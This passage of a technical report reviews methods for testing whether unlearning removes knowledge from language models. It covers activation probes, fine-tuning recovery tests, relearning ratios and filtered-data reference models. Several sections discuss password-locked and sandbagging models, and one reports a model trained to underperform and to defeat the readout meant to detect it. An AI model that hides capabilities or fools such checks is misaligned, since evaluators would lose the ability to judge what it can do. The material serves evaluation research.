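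The lens can easily miss information, because a middle layer may not represent "Vienna" in the form that the final step expects. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, deal with this by training a new version of the final step, a decoder, for each layer. They train it on some of the forget set's questions and answers, then have it write answers to the rest. On a news benchmark question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. They also found leakage in models treated with RMU, although researchers had found none when they probed those models with multiple-choice questions.

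Such a decoder is far larger than a probe for twelve cities. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, it has about 131 million weights. That is enough to learn facts about the subject from its training questions, so an assessor using this method should also train the same decoder on a reference model that was never taught the subject.

### Which answer the model recognises

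Dingeto borrowed a method from lie detection. In a Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's version gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads the activations at the last token of each option. It first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each of these, Dingeto subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one, then averages the differences:

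$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big(x_{q,\text{right}}-\bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\Big).$$

On a new question, the readout picks the option whose activations point furthest along $w$. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but a more useful baseline is the readout's score on questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

| Model | Treatment | Readout finds the right answer | Baseline |
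|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five families | Prompt telling them to deceive | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Password lock | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit-breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 39% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 36% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 38% (85% before) | 35% |

The readout finds the answer when a model has learned to hide it, but its accuracy falls to about the baseline after unlearning. With only ten known questions, it reached 82% on Gemma, about the same as with 160. The signal in Gemma was strongest in the middle layers and weak near the output, so an assessor who looked only at the last layer would have missed it.

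The unlearning results are less clear than the table suggests. On Zephyr-7B, the readout still found 46% of the answers after RMU and 51% after NPO, down from 91%. Łucki and colleagues' optimised prompt got many right answers from a Zephyr model treated with RMU, so a prompt may still elicit the answers even when the readout is low. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, the readout for biology also fell, from 91% to 68%, which suggests that some of the drop comes from general disruption to the model. The readout also cannot distinguish knowledge that a treatment erased from knowledge the model never had, so the assessor needs the original model for comparison.

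She also needs it to check that the readout works. In some models, a few numbers in each list of activations are so large that they swamp the rest. On Gemma 3, the readout found 39% of the answers before Dingeto rescaled the activations and 74% after. Someone who skipped the rescaling could have concluded that the model didn't know the answers when the readout was at fault.

If a model declines to answer, an assessor can also look for the direction in its activations that produces refusals, remove it while the model runs, and check whether the model then answers correctly. This works only if a single direction controls refusal.

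### Whether the model has memorised a passage

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) uses a probe to look for memorised text instead of answers. The main test model, Pythia-70M, has only 70 million parameters but can recite the MIT software licence almost word for word. Rupa and Andy collected seven passages the model had memorised and wrote a control for each in the same style. The licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".

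A probe trained on one passage and its control will tell them apart perfectly by their words alone. Rupa and Andy therefore trained it on all but one passage and tested it on the one left out. They also measured how well a probe could separate two sets of controls, neither of which the model had memorised. In the middle layers of larger models, this probe was right 70% to 80% of the time, so a score of 80% could come from style alone.

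They then tried to make Pythia forget the passages. The table shows how much each treatment reduced the average log-probability of the memorised text, how much general ability the model kept (the original model's perplexity on other text divided by the treated model's), and the probe's accuracy at the last layer.

| Treatment | Reduction in recall (nats per token) | Ability kept | Probe accuracy |
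|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.2 | 2% | 0.93 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 39% | 0.93 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67% | 0.86 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 1.05 | 79% | 0.93 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that changing a model's output does not change the underlying memory. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. RMU hardly reduced recall, so its results can't show what happens after successful forgetting, and gradient ascent wrecked the model. When they shuffled the labels 200 times and took the probe's best accuracy across layers two to six, at least 5% of the shuffles reached 0.93. That threshold is too strict for the table's figures, which come from a single layer, where a high score by chance is less likely. Even so, seven passages are too few to distinguish a signal from chance with much confidence.

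A Pythia model with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, also showed about three-fifths of the average effect. But the effect there was strongest in the first layer and gone by the last, while in the trained model it persisted. The architecture therefore probably doesn't explain the last-layer figures.

A better-controlled result comes from a much smaller model trained first to memorise nine strings and then to imitate a second model that had never stored any. Afterwards, its chance of reciting a string was about as low as the second model's, but the probe scored 0.92 at its best layer, compared with only 0.66 in the second model. Imitation training had matched the second model's behaviour without matching its activations.

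Rupa and Andy also warn that a probe's raw accuracy can mislead anyone who uses it to certify forgetting. Their own treatment, which trains a model against the probe, reduced raw accuracy at the last layer to zero. Zero accuracy does not show erasure, because a probe that is wrong every time separates the two kinds of text perfectly once its labels are reversed. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction raises the average score of a useless probe to about 0.66 on seven passages, so the assessor should compare the corrected score with scores from shuffled labels, corrected in the same way.

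### Why the two studies seem to disagree

After NPO, Dingeto's readout falls to about the baseline in Qwen, while Rupa and Andy's probe gives the same reading as before in Pythia, mainly because the two methods measure different things. Dingeto's readout shows which of four answers a model treats as correct, so it works only if the model connects the question with the fact. Rupa and Andy's probe shows whether a passage already in the prompt resembles text that the model has memorised. NPO may leave a model able to recognise memorised text but unable to recall it.

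The two studies also used very different models, and Pythia lost most of its general ability after NPO. For dangerous capabilities, Dingeto's readout is closer to what an assessor needs to know, because recognising a text does little to help a model use it. Recognition matters more in disputes about copyright or private data, which can depend on whether the model still stores the text.

Results on invented facts may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining either. Rupa and Andy taught Pythia a new string by fine-tuning, then tested a probe trained on passages Pythia had memorised in pretraining. The probe scored 0.50 on the new string at almost every layer, no better than chance. A probe that works on TOFU's invented facts still needs testing on knowledge from pretraining.

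### Measuring how scattered the activations are

*The Geometry of Ignorance*, by Peleg and colleagues, proposes a way to measure a model's knowledge of a subject without having it write anything. They take questions about a subject such as Harry Potter, each followed by its right answer, and make a copy of each with invented names, so that Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They run the model on both versions, average each version's activations over all the tokens, and subtract one average from the other. The difference should contain what the model associates with the real names. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. The paper calls this scatter fragmentation.

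One of their measures splits the questions into ten batches, finds each batch's average direction $d_b$, scaled to length one, and averages $\lVert d_a-d_b\rVert^2$ over all pairs of batches. The result is 0 if every batch has the same direction and 2 if the directions are orthogonal.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, in ten models. Fragmentation was higher for TOFU in every model, by an average of 1.2 on this scale. But Harry Potter has a small cast, while TOFU covers 200 unrelated authors. Replacing "Harry" with "Alex" in many questions will shift the activations in much the same direction each time, whether or not the model knows the books, while replacing a different name in each question won't. Some of the gap may therefore come from the names rather than from what the models know. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that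 their substitutions could introduce artefacts of this general kind.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the analysis. Relative to the variation between models, the gap was about 19 standard deviations in the main results, which use the layer where it is largest. It was 3 standard deviations at a fixed depth in nine models, and 0.7 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, in a separate re-extraction on nine models.

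Peleg and colleagues then measured fragmentation in their unlearned models and compared it with how much knowledge various attacks recovered. Several measures of fragmentation correlated with recovery, at about 0.5 in absolute value, but the sign depended on the attack. More fragmentation went with less recovery from examples in the prompt, but with more recovery from optimised prompts and from steering the activations. Two of these correlations used other versions of the measure, which may explain part of the difference. The examples in the prompt also recovered almost nothing on average, which left little to predict and weakens that result. An assessor can't yet use a fragmentation score to tell whether a model is safe.

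### Why a reading can mislead

Information in the activations may have no effect on the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues show this for the final step, which computes the token scores from the activations $h$ as $Wh$, up to a constant. If $Wv$ is the same number for every token, adding any amount of the direction $v$ to the activations changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities the same. A probe could read a birthplace stored along $v$, but the final step could not use it to produce the answer.

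Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether it uses the information a probe reads. When Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction from one layer of Pythia, the probe's signal there fell by three-quarters, but the average probability of each memorised token fell by at most 11%. The model was reciting the text in some other way. Dingeto instead added the readout's direction to a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so it appears to use at least part of what the readout finds.

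Information that can be read from a model's activations can matter even if the model does not currently use it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning and finds that much about the forgotten data remains linearly readable. The more information the two versions share, the more vulnerable the unlearned model tends to be to attacks that reconstruct the data.

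A probe can also miss knowledge that the model has. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't read a fact that depends on how two activations interact. For example, if two activations have the same sign for Paris and opposite signs for Oslo, no weighted sum of them separates the cities. A more flexible classifier could separate them, but it could also learn more on its own from the training data, which makes the control task more important.

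Knowledge can also be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Activations reflect what the model computes for one input, and a treatment may stop a question from retrieving a fact that is still stored. This may be why Kaleem's probes found nothing in models that relearned the birthplaces so quickly.

Developers can also train a model to defeat the readout. Dingeto trained a copy of Gemma both to underperform unless it saw a trigger and to keep the readout from finding the right option. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when it saw the trigger, but when the trigger was absent the readout found only 34% of the right answers, about the baseline. A non-linear probe did no better. An assessor with reason to distrust a developer should therefore give little weight to a low readout score.

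Finally, a probe needs a short list of possible answers. Dingeto extended the readout to open questions by using the model's own sampled answers as the options. On trivia questions, the readout picked the right option 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. The method would be harder to apply to a skill such as planning an experiment or finding a software flaw, where there may be no single right answer.

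### Cost and access

Reading activations takes little computation. Each question needs one pass through the model, with no text to generate, and a linear classifier trains in seconds or minutes. Peleg and colleagues estimate that collecting activations for their comparison of known and unknown subjects took about half an hour per model on two GPUs. Most of the work is writing labelled questions, matching the controls and, where possible, training a reference model that was never taught the material.

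Access is the harder requirement, because commercial interfaces generally return text and sometimes probabilities. An assessor therefore needs either the weights or a developer who will run the probe for her. If the developer runs it, she should choose the questions and controls herself, keep the test questions secret until the probe is trained, and also ask for readings from the original model.

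## Fine-tuning on material that does not contain the answers

A probe can miss knowledge that is in the weights but does not reach the activations. An assessor who can change the weights can still look for it by briefly fine-tuning the treated model on material that does not contain the answers to her test questions, then asking the questions. If the model's score recovers, the knowledge was already in the weights, because the fine-tuning material could not have supplied it.

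Suppose a developer has used unlearning on facts about 200 invented authors, including the novelist from Bergen. The assessor fine-tunes the model on correct answers about 150 of the others, none of which mention her, then asks where she was born. If the model answers "Bergen", and a reference model that was never taught these facts does not after the same fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has undone whatever kept the first model from answering.

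This can work because most treatments hide many facts in the same way. A model that has learned to decline every question about the authors can stop declining them after it is corrected on some. If a treatment hid each fact separately, correcting one would do little to recover the rest.

### The split-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the original model and $U$ the unlearning treatment. The treatment has removed the answer if

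$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the weights after a successful treatment would look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to get the answers back:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
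2. Apply the unlearning treatment to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into five groups, and fine-tune the treated model on the correct answers in four.
4. Test it on the fifth.

Each group had 157 questions, which left 628 for training. Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions, and the birth years of invented people. For MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten categories with little in common, then trained on four and tested on another, so the recovery had to transfer between subjects. They treated the model with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered its score on retained material by at most 5%.

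Fine-tuning on four groups brought the score on the fifth close to the original model's. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the treated model's score after fine-tuning divided by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% in all these tests. Giving the original model the same training is the right comparison, but the ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the treated model scores 61.6%. Corrected for the 25% expected from guessing, the recovery fraction is (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 0.81, which is still a large recovery. But a treated model that had lost the knowledge and guessed at random would have a recovery rate of 36%, which could be mistaken for partial recovery.

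Llama had never seen the invented birthdays, so they provide a baseline. Without being taught them, it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out people after the same kind of fine-tuning, so training on some birthdays did little to reveal others. The six points above chance may be noise, because 31.2% was the best score Deeb and Roger could get, and the best of many scores on 157 questions will usually beat chance by a few points.

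They also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the suppressed knowledge. They taught Llama the birthdays by changing only the lower half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the upper half alone, which left the knowledge in place below. The material to keep was other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress particular people's birth years instead of refusing the whole subject. Its score on the people targeted for forgetting fell to 32%. Fine-tuning on some of them raised the score on the rest to 92%, a recovery fraction of about 0.91 if the untaught model's 31.2% is the reference score.

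The test is therefore good at detecting this kind of hiding, but Deeb and Roger point out that it would probably fail if a treatment hid each fact in a different part of the model. It also requires facts that are independent of each other. A skill such as programming does not divide into independent pieces, so an assessor who trains the model on half of it may also teach it the other half.

### Choosing the training material

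Fine-tuning on other forgotten facts is the most direct choice, because it targets the same unlearning treatment. But an outside assessor may not have access to those facts, and if they are hazardous, using them means handling material the developer wanted removed. Related harmless text avoids both problems.

Łucki and colleagues used the WMDP biology questions to test RMU, NPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Zephyr-7B. DPO, used here as a form of refusal tuning, trained the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer. They then fine-tuned each model on a few examples from the forget set, or on a few from the retain set, which covers general biology. The original model scored 64.4%. The recovery fractions below use 25%, the score for guessing, as the reference.

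| Treatment | Before fine-tuning | 5 forget-set examples | 10 retain-set examples | Recovery fraction, before → after retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 0.12 → 0.93 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 0.11 → 0.70 |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 0.07 → 0.81 |

Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the RMU model's recovery fraction to 0.95. (Feng and colleagues cite 62.4% as a retain-set result, but Łucki and colleagues' table lists it as a forget-set result.) The retain-set figure is more useful here because ten examples of general biology cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions about hazardous biology.

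This result doesn't depend much on the reference score, unlike the result for the optimised prompt. Even if a model trained on ordinary biology but no hazardous material would score 50%, the RMU model's fraction after ten retain-set examples is 0.81.

NPO recovered least, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. It had also done more general damage than RMU, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. But all three models recovered fully with 1,000 retain-set examples, so ten were probably too few for NPO. A thousand biology examples could also teach a model something, and fine-tuning a reference model that was never taught the material on the same examples would have shown how much.

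RMU may be weak because it moves the activations for all hazardous text towards a single fixed vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond forgetting* that for a close relative of RMU the vector has to stay fixed during unlearning, since a new random vector at every step would push the activations in unrelated directions and leave them near where they started. A few training steps could reverse a shift that all the hazardous text shares. Łucki and colleagues found support for this without fine-tuning. They compared the RMU model with the original to find the direction of the shift at each layer, then removed it while the RMU model ran. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, level with the original.

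In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how related the training text has to be to the unlearned material. They call the effect benign relearning, because the text is harmless and does not contain the answers. In a small experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" often appeared, then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. They fine-tuned it on various texts, none containing "Mark" after "Anthony", and counted how often it completed the pair.

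| Fine-tuning text | Pair recovered |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

Recovery also depended on how often the pair had appeared in the memorised data. After 17 training steps, the model always recovered the pair if it had appeared seven times, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Facts that occur once in a forget set may therefore be the hardest to recover this way, even if traces of them remain.

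They also tried the method on WMDP. They gathered public articles on topics related to 15 of the questions, had GPT write general background from them, and checked that the text did not directly answer any test question. Zephyr models that had undergone unlearning answered 70 questions without seeing the options, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Unlearning with gradient difference lowered this to 1.1, and fine-tuning on the background text raised it to 5.2. With NPO, another unlearning method, the average fell to 1.0 and rose to 5.1 after fine-tuning.

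These grades are weaker evidence than they appear, because they reward relevance and good writing as well as correctness. The treated models wrote gibberish, which earns the lowest grade, but a model with no hazardous knowledge could earn a higher grade by writing fluent general biology. Some of the rise may therefore come from restored fluency.

Fine-tuning on entirely unrelated text can also restore a score. Doshi and Stickland restored Llama's biology score after RMU by fine-tuning on general web text, which is the least likely to teach any biology. Unrelated text is also the least reliable at restoring scores, as the gibberish row above suggests. Text on the same topic may fail too, since sentence form mattered more than topic in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. An assessor should therefore start with unrelated text, then try related harmless text in several forms, and use other forgotten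 facts last. Recovery at an earlier step is stronger evidence that the capability was suppressed, so she can stop once the score recovers.

### Refusals, passwords and deliberate underperformance

Fine-tuning works well on refusal tuning, as the DPO results show. Deliberate underperformance needs a different kind of test model, because the assessor has to know that the capability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models with a password lock. They collected problems $x$ and trained a model on two versions of each:

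$$\{(x,\ \text{weak answer})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\ \text{strong answer})\}.$$

Greenblatt and colleagues took the strong answers from a capable model or an answer key. The weak answers came from a much smaller model, which they trained to imitate the strong answers so that it at least attempted the task. They then tried to restore the locked model's performance without using the password, by fine-tuning it on good solutions (called demonstrations) to other problems.

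In programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full written solution and easier to memorise. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so a comparison with a model that was never taught the capability is hardly necessary for the written tasks. A few hundred questions might teach something, so an assessor using that many should also fine-tune a model that lacks the capability on the same questions.

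Poor demonstrations are a larger problem. When the locked models were trained on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama 7B but fell short of their own performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not help. This matters when a model is better than any available teacher. Greenblatt and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude, as a case where fine-tuning could have led evaluators to underestimate the model.

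Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and fine-tuning usually unlocked a model across domains even when each domain had its own password, though less evenly on MMLU. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked were not very effective. An assessor who suspects underperformance should therefore train the model on the kinds of problems it fails, not only on subjects where it already performs well.

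An assessor who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version they call expert iteration, in which the model attempts many problems, is trained on its best attempts, and then repeats the cycle. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining code errors. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a small model that rarely solved the problems, leaving few correct attempts to reward. The method failed on a model locked to produce random tokens, because there was nothing to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also failed to recover a strongly locked programming skill in a newer model, but that fine-tuning on a smaller, trusted model's answers restored it.

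All of these models were locked on purpose, and the lock may be easier to undo than suppression that arises in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern by training very small models from scratch with the lock in place. These models did unlock, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning. The strength of the locking also varies between studies. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), 300 steps of training did not produce a lock, and without the password the model behaved about halfway between its locked and unlocked states. A check tried only on weakly locked models will seem more sensitive than it is.

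Newer work tries to unlock models without changing their weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) takes as established that demonstrations restore password-locked capabilities, and tries to restore them by altering activations in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a method of this kind does as well as fine-tuning. The method determines what to change from about 40 pairs of runs, in which the same model answers honestly in one run and underperforms in the other. An assessor who doesn't know the password or trigger may have no honest runs to compare, so fine-tuning remains more practical for her.

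### What can mislead

The most common error is to train on facts that reveal the test answers. Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 showed that training a model on facts about some invented authors can help it answer questions about others who look unrelated. Real benchmarks also contain near-duplicates. Deeb and Roger removed WMDP questions that resembled one another or relied on the same skill, which left 785 of 3,260. Their filter was deliberately strict, and most of the questions it removed probably would not have revealed test answers, but a random split of the full set would have put some closely related questions in both the training and test sets.

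An apparent recovery can depend on the format of the questions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models treated with RMU and NPO on retain-set biology. When they scored the WMDP questions by the most probable letter, the models nearly matched the original. When they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, the recovery was much weaker, particularly for NPO. Hu and colleagues brought back multiple-choice answers from an RMU model but could not get it to complete sentences. The restored ability may be real but usable only in one format, and anyone assessing the danger needs to know which one.

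In experiments by Feng and colleagues, recovery also tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. They applied NPO to multiple-choice questions and RMU to running text, then fine-tuned each model on retain-set material in both formats. An assessor who doesn't know which format the developer used for unlearning could pick the slower one and stop too soon.

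*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a little training in one form of request improved a model's retrieval of facts it had never seen in that form. So a model with no suppressed knowledge may also improve with practice on multiple-choice questions. The facts are in its weights in either case, but the gain isn't evidence that a treatment hid them. Deeb and Roger's comparison accounts for this because the original model gets the same practice.

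Too little fine-tuning can make a suppressed capability look absent. Deeb and Roger recovered as much from a model treated with RepNoise, which is designed to make fine-tuning harder, as from the original, but only after searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they used elsewhere. But in Hu and colleagues' test on TOFU, training beyond 40 steps lowered the success rate, perhaps because the model began to fit the new text too closely. Their recovery rate was over 70% for lightly treated models and fell as unlearning went further. Failure on a heavily treated model could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the assessor trained for too few or too many steps.

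General damage to a model can look like forgetting. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, gradient difference cut the share of facts recoverable from a small Ministral model from 88% to 36%, but 55% of the model's outputs on the forget questions were gibberish. Its score on MMLU, a standard test of general ability, barely moved (65.3% to 64.6%), so that test would not have revealed the problem. Fine-tuning on ordinary text may repair such output without uncovering any knowledge, and the score on the forget questions will rise because a fluent model guesses better than one that writes nonsense. Asking the treated model control questions about untaught facts before and after the fine-tuning will reveal this effect, but a reference model won't, since it was never damaged.

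### Running the check

A sound run needs these steps:

1. Search the training material for the test answers and for close paraphrases of the test questions. For the split-facts test, remove facts that share a source or a pattern.
2. Give identical fine-tuning to the treated model, the original and the never-taught reference. If there is no reference, include test questions about facts that no model was taught.
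3. Try several learning rates and lengths of training, and choose between them on a separate group of questions. Deeb and Roger chose on the questions they reported, which makes every score slightly too high.
4. Score written answers as well as letters, and count gibberish separately.
5. Repeat with another split of the facts and another random seed, then report the recovery fraction alongside the raw scores.
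6. Run the same procedure on a model with a known hidden capability. If it fails there, a failure on the model under test says little.

Fine-tuning a small model takes little computation. Deeb and Roger's settings, with 628 training questions, six passes through them, six learning rates and two splits, require about 45,000 question-passes per model. At 150 tokens a question, that is 6.8 million tokens, which would take one data-centre GPU perhaps an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, or about three hours for the treated model, the original and the reference together. Łucki and colleagues' smallest runs used five examples and three passes, which takes minutes. Larger models need more computation, and for the largest ones most of it goes to the search over settings, because each setting requires another training run. Preparing the questions will probably take longer than the training. The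 assessor also needs the weights, or a service that will fine-tune the model without filtering out her training material.

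## How quickly the capability returns

Fine-tuning on other material can fail to recover facts that a treatment has hidden individually. An assessor can instead train the treated model on the facts it seems to lack. Any capable model will eventually learn them, so a recovered score alone doesn't show that the model still had them. The evidence is how quickly it learns, since a model that still has the facts should need far fewer examples than one learning them for the first time.

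### The relearning ratio

The assessor fine-tunes the treated model and a never-taught reference on the same examples and scores both at intervals on reworded questions. Let $n(s)$ be the number of examples a model has trained on when it first reaches the score $s$. The relearning ratio is

$$R(s)=\frac{n_{\text{reference}}(s)}{n_{\text{treated}}(s)}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the treated model learns the capability as slowly as a model that was never taught it, which is how this report defines absence. A ratio far above 1 points to suppression. The scores below are invented.

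| Training examples | Treated | Never-taught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 28% |
| 50 | 50% | 29% |
| 200 | 70% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 85% | 70% |
| 32,000 | 88% | 85% |

The treated model reaches 70% after 200 examples and the reference after 8,000, a ratio of 40. At a target of 50%, the ratio would be 1,000/50, or 20. At 85% it would be 32,000/8,000, or 4, perhaps because the treated model has really lost some of the facts and has to learn them like any other model. An assessor who picks the target after seeing these curves could therefore get a ratio anywhere from 4 to 40. She should set the target beforehand, for instance halfway between the reference's starting score and the original model's score.

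The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters as much. Suppose the assessor chose a learning rate by trying several on the treated model, but the reference learns best at a higher one. At that higher rate, the reference might need 2,000 examples instead of 8,000 to reach 70%, and the ratio would fall from 40 to 10. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) avoids this problem when measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to teach medicine to models that have read little of it. It gives each model the learning rate and schedule with which that model reaches the target soonest, then averages over three random seeds, because retraining alone can shift a model's scores.

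The ratio can also depend on whether the assessor counts examples, tokens or training steps. A model that goes through 200 examples ten times has seen 200 distinct examples but 2,000 in total, so she should say which number she used. If the reference never reaches the target, she can give only a lower limit on the ratio. For example, if the treated model needs 500 steps and the reference is still short of the target after 10,000, the ratio is at least 20.

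The area between the two learning curves avoids choosing a target. If $S(n)$ is a model's score after $n$ examples, the average gap between the curves is

$$A=\frac{1}{\ln(n_{\max}/n_{\min})}\int_{n_{\min}}^{n_{\max}}\frac{S_{\text{treated}}(n)-S_{\text{reference}}(n)}{n}\,dn.$$

Dividing by $n$ gives every doubling of the examples equal weight. If the points in the table are joined by straight lines on this logarithmic scale, the average gap between 50 and 32,000 examples is about 23 points. On an ordinary scale it is about 12 points, because three-quarters of the range comes after 8,000 examples, when the curves have nearly met. The area is still useful alongside the ratio, but the assessor has to choose a scale and an end point instead of a target.

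### Models that never read the material

Computing the ratio requires a reference model that really lacks the capability, and for large models that means controlling the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models this way, one on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and others on the same mixture with biothreat-related documents filtered out.

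Their main filter removed every training document that contained at least two key terms that a language model had listed from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. It took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that uses more specialised text. In a gentler version, a trained classifier put harmless documents back in the final stage. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers saw no loss of ability on general tests, including tests of other academic subjects.

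Measuring the gap took care, because the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also scored 1,076 questions by the probability of each answer separately, without showing the options, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance.

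O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set. Each run went through the documents twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two trained a small set of added weights. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, while the methods that developers apply after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the post-training methods they tested, which were circuit-breaking with and without extra training against disturbances to the activations.

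Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text separated the circuit-broken models from the filtered ones even more clearly. Circuit-breaking soon stopped working, so those models still had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge.

These filtered models are the nearest thing to true absence at a realistic scale. The researchers know what they removed, they removed it before the model could learn from it, and they can compare the result with an unfiltered model trained by the same recipe. But 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the models are weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that their fine-tuning gives only a lower limit on what a better attempt could recover. Filtering probably can't provide a reference for every capability. It works on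 precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, whereas a skill such as programming or persuasion draws on too much of the training text to cut out.

### What filtering leaves behind

A filtered model lacks the stored facts but keeps the general biology and reading ability needed to use them when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

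A model can also appear to recover knowledge it never had. Disturbing the filtered models' activations, using a disturbance optimised on 32 held-out questions, raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but not their scores when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance brought out tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. In another experiment they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, and scores on the biothreat questions often went up. False documents can't teach true answers, so this gain probably also came from cues in the questions.

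Some relevant text also gets past any filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. They removed medicine from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding individual tokens. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as badly as their largest document-filtered model, and more than 7,000 times less to predict it as badly as their largest token-filtered model. A model trained without medical documents can therefore still know quite a lot of medicine, and the filtering method affects every ratio that uses the filtered model as the reference.

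Results from Glarou and Jaggi show how much the choice of recovery target also matters. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then fine-tuned on medical papers until each model predicted new papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Filtered models with up to a billion parameters needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million, more than 2,000 times as many. The studies differ in subject, model size and filter, but much of the gap probably comes from what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it needs the facts to answer specific questions in virology. An assessor who chose the easier target might conclude that even a filtered model's knowledge had been suppressed rather than absent.

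### Forgetting that relearning can reverse

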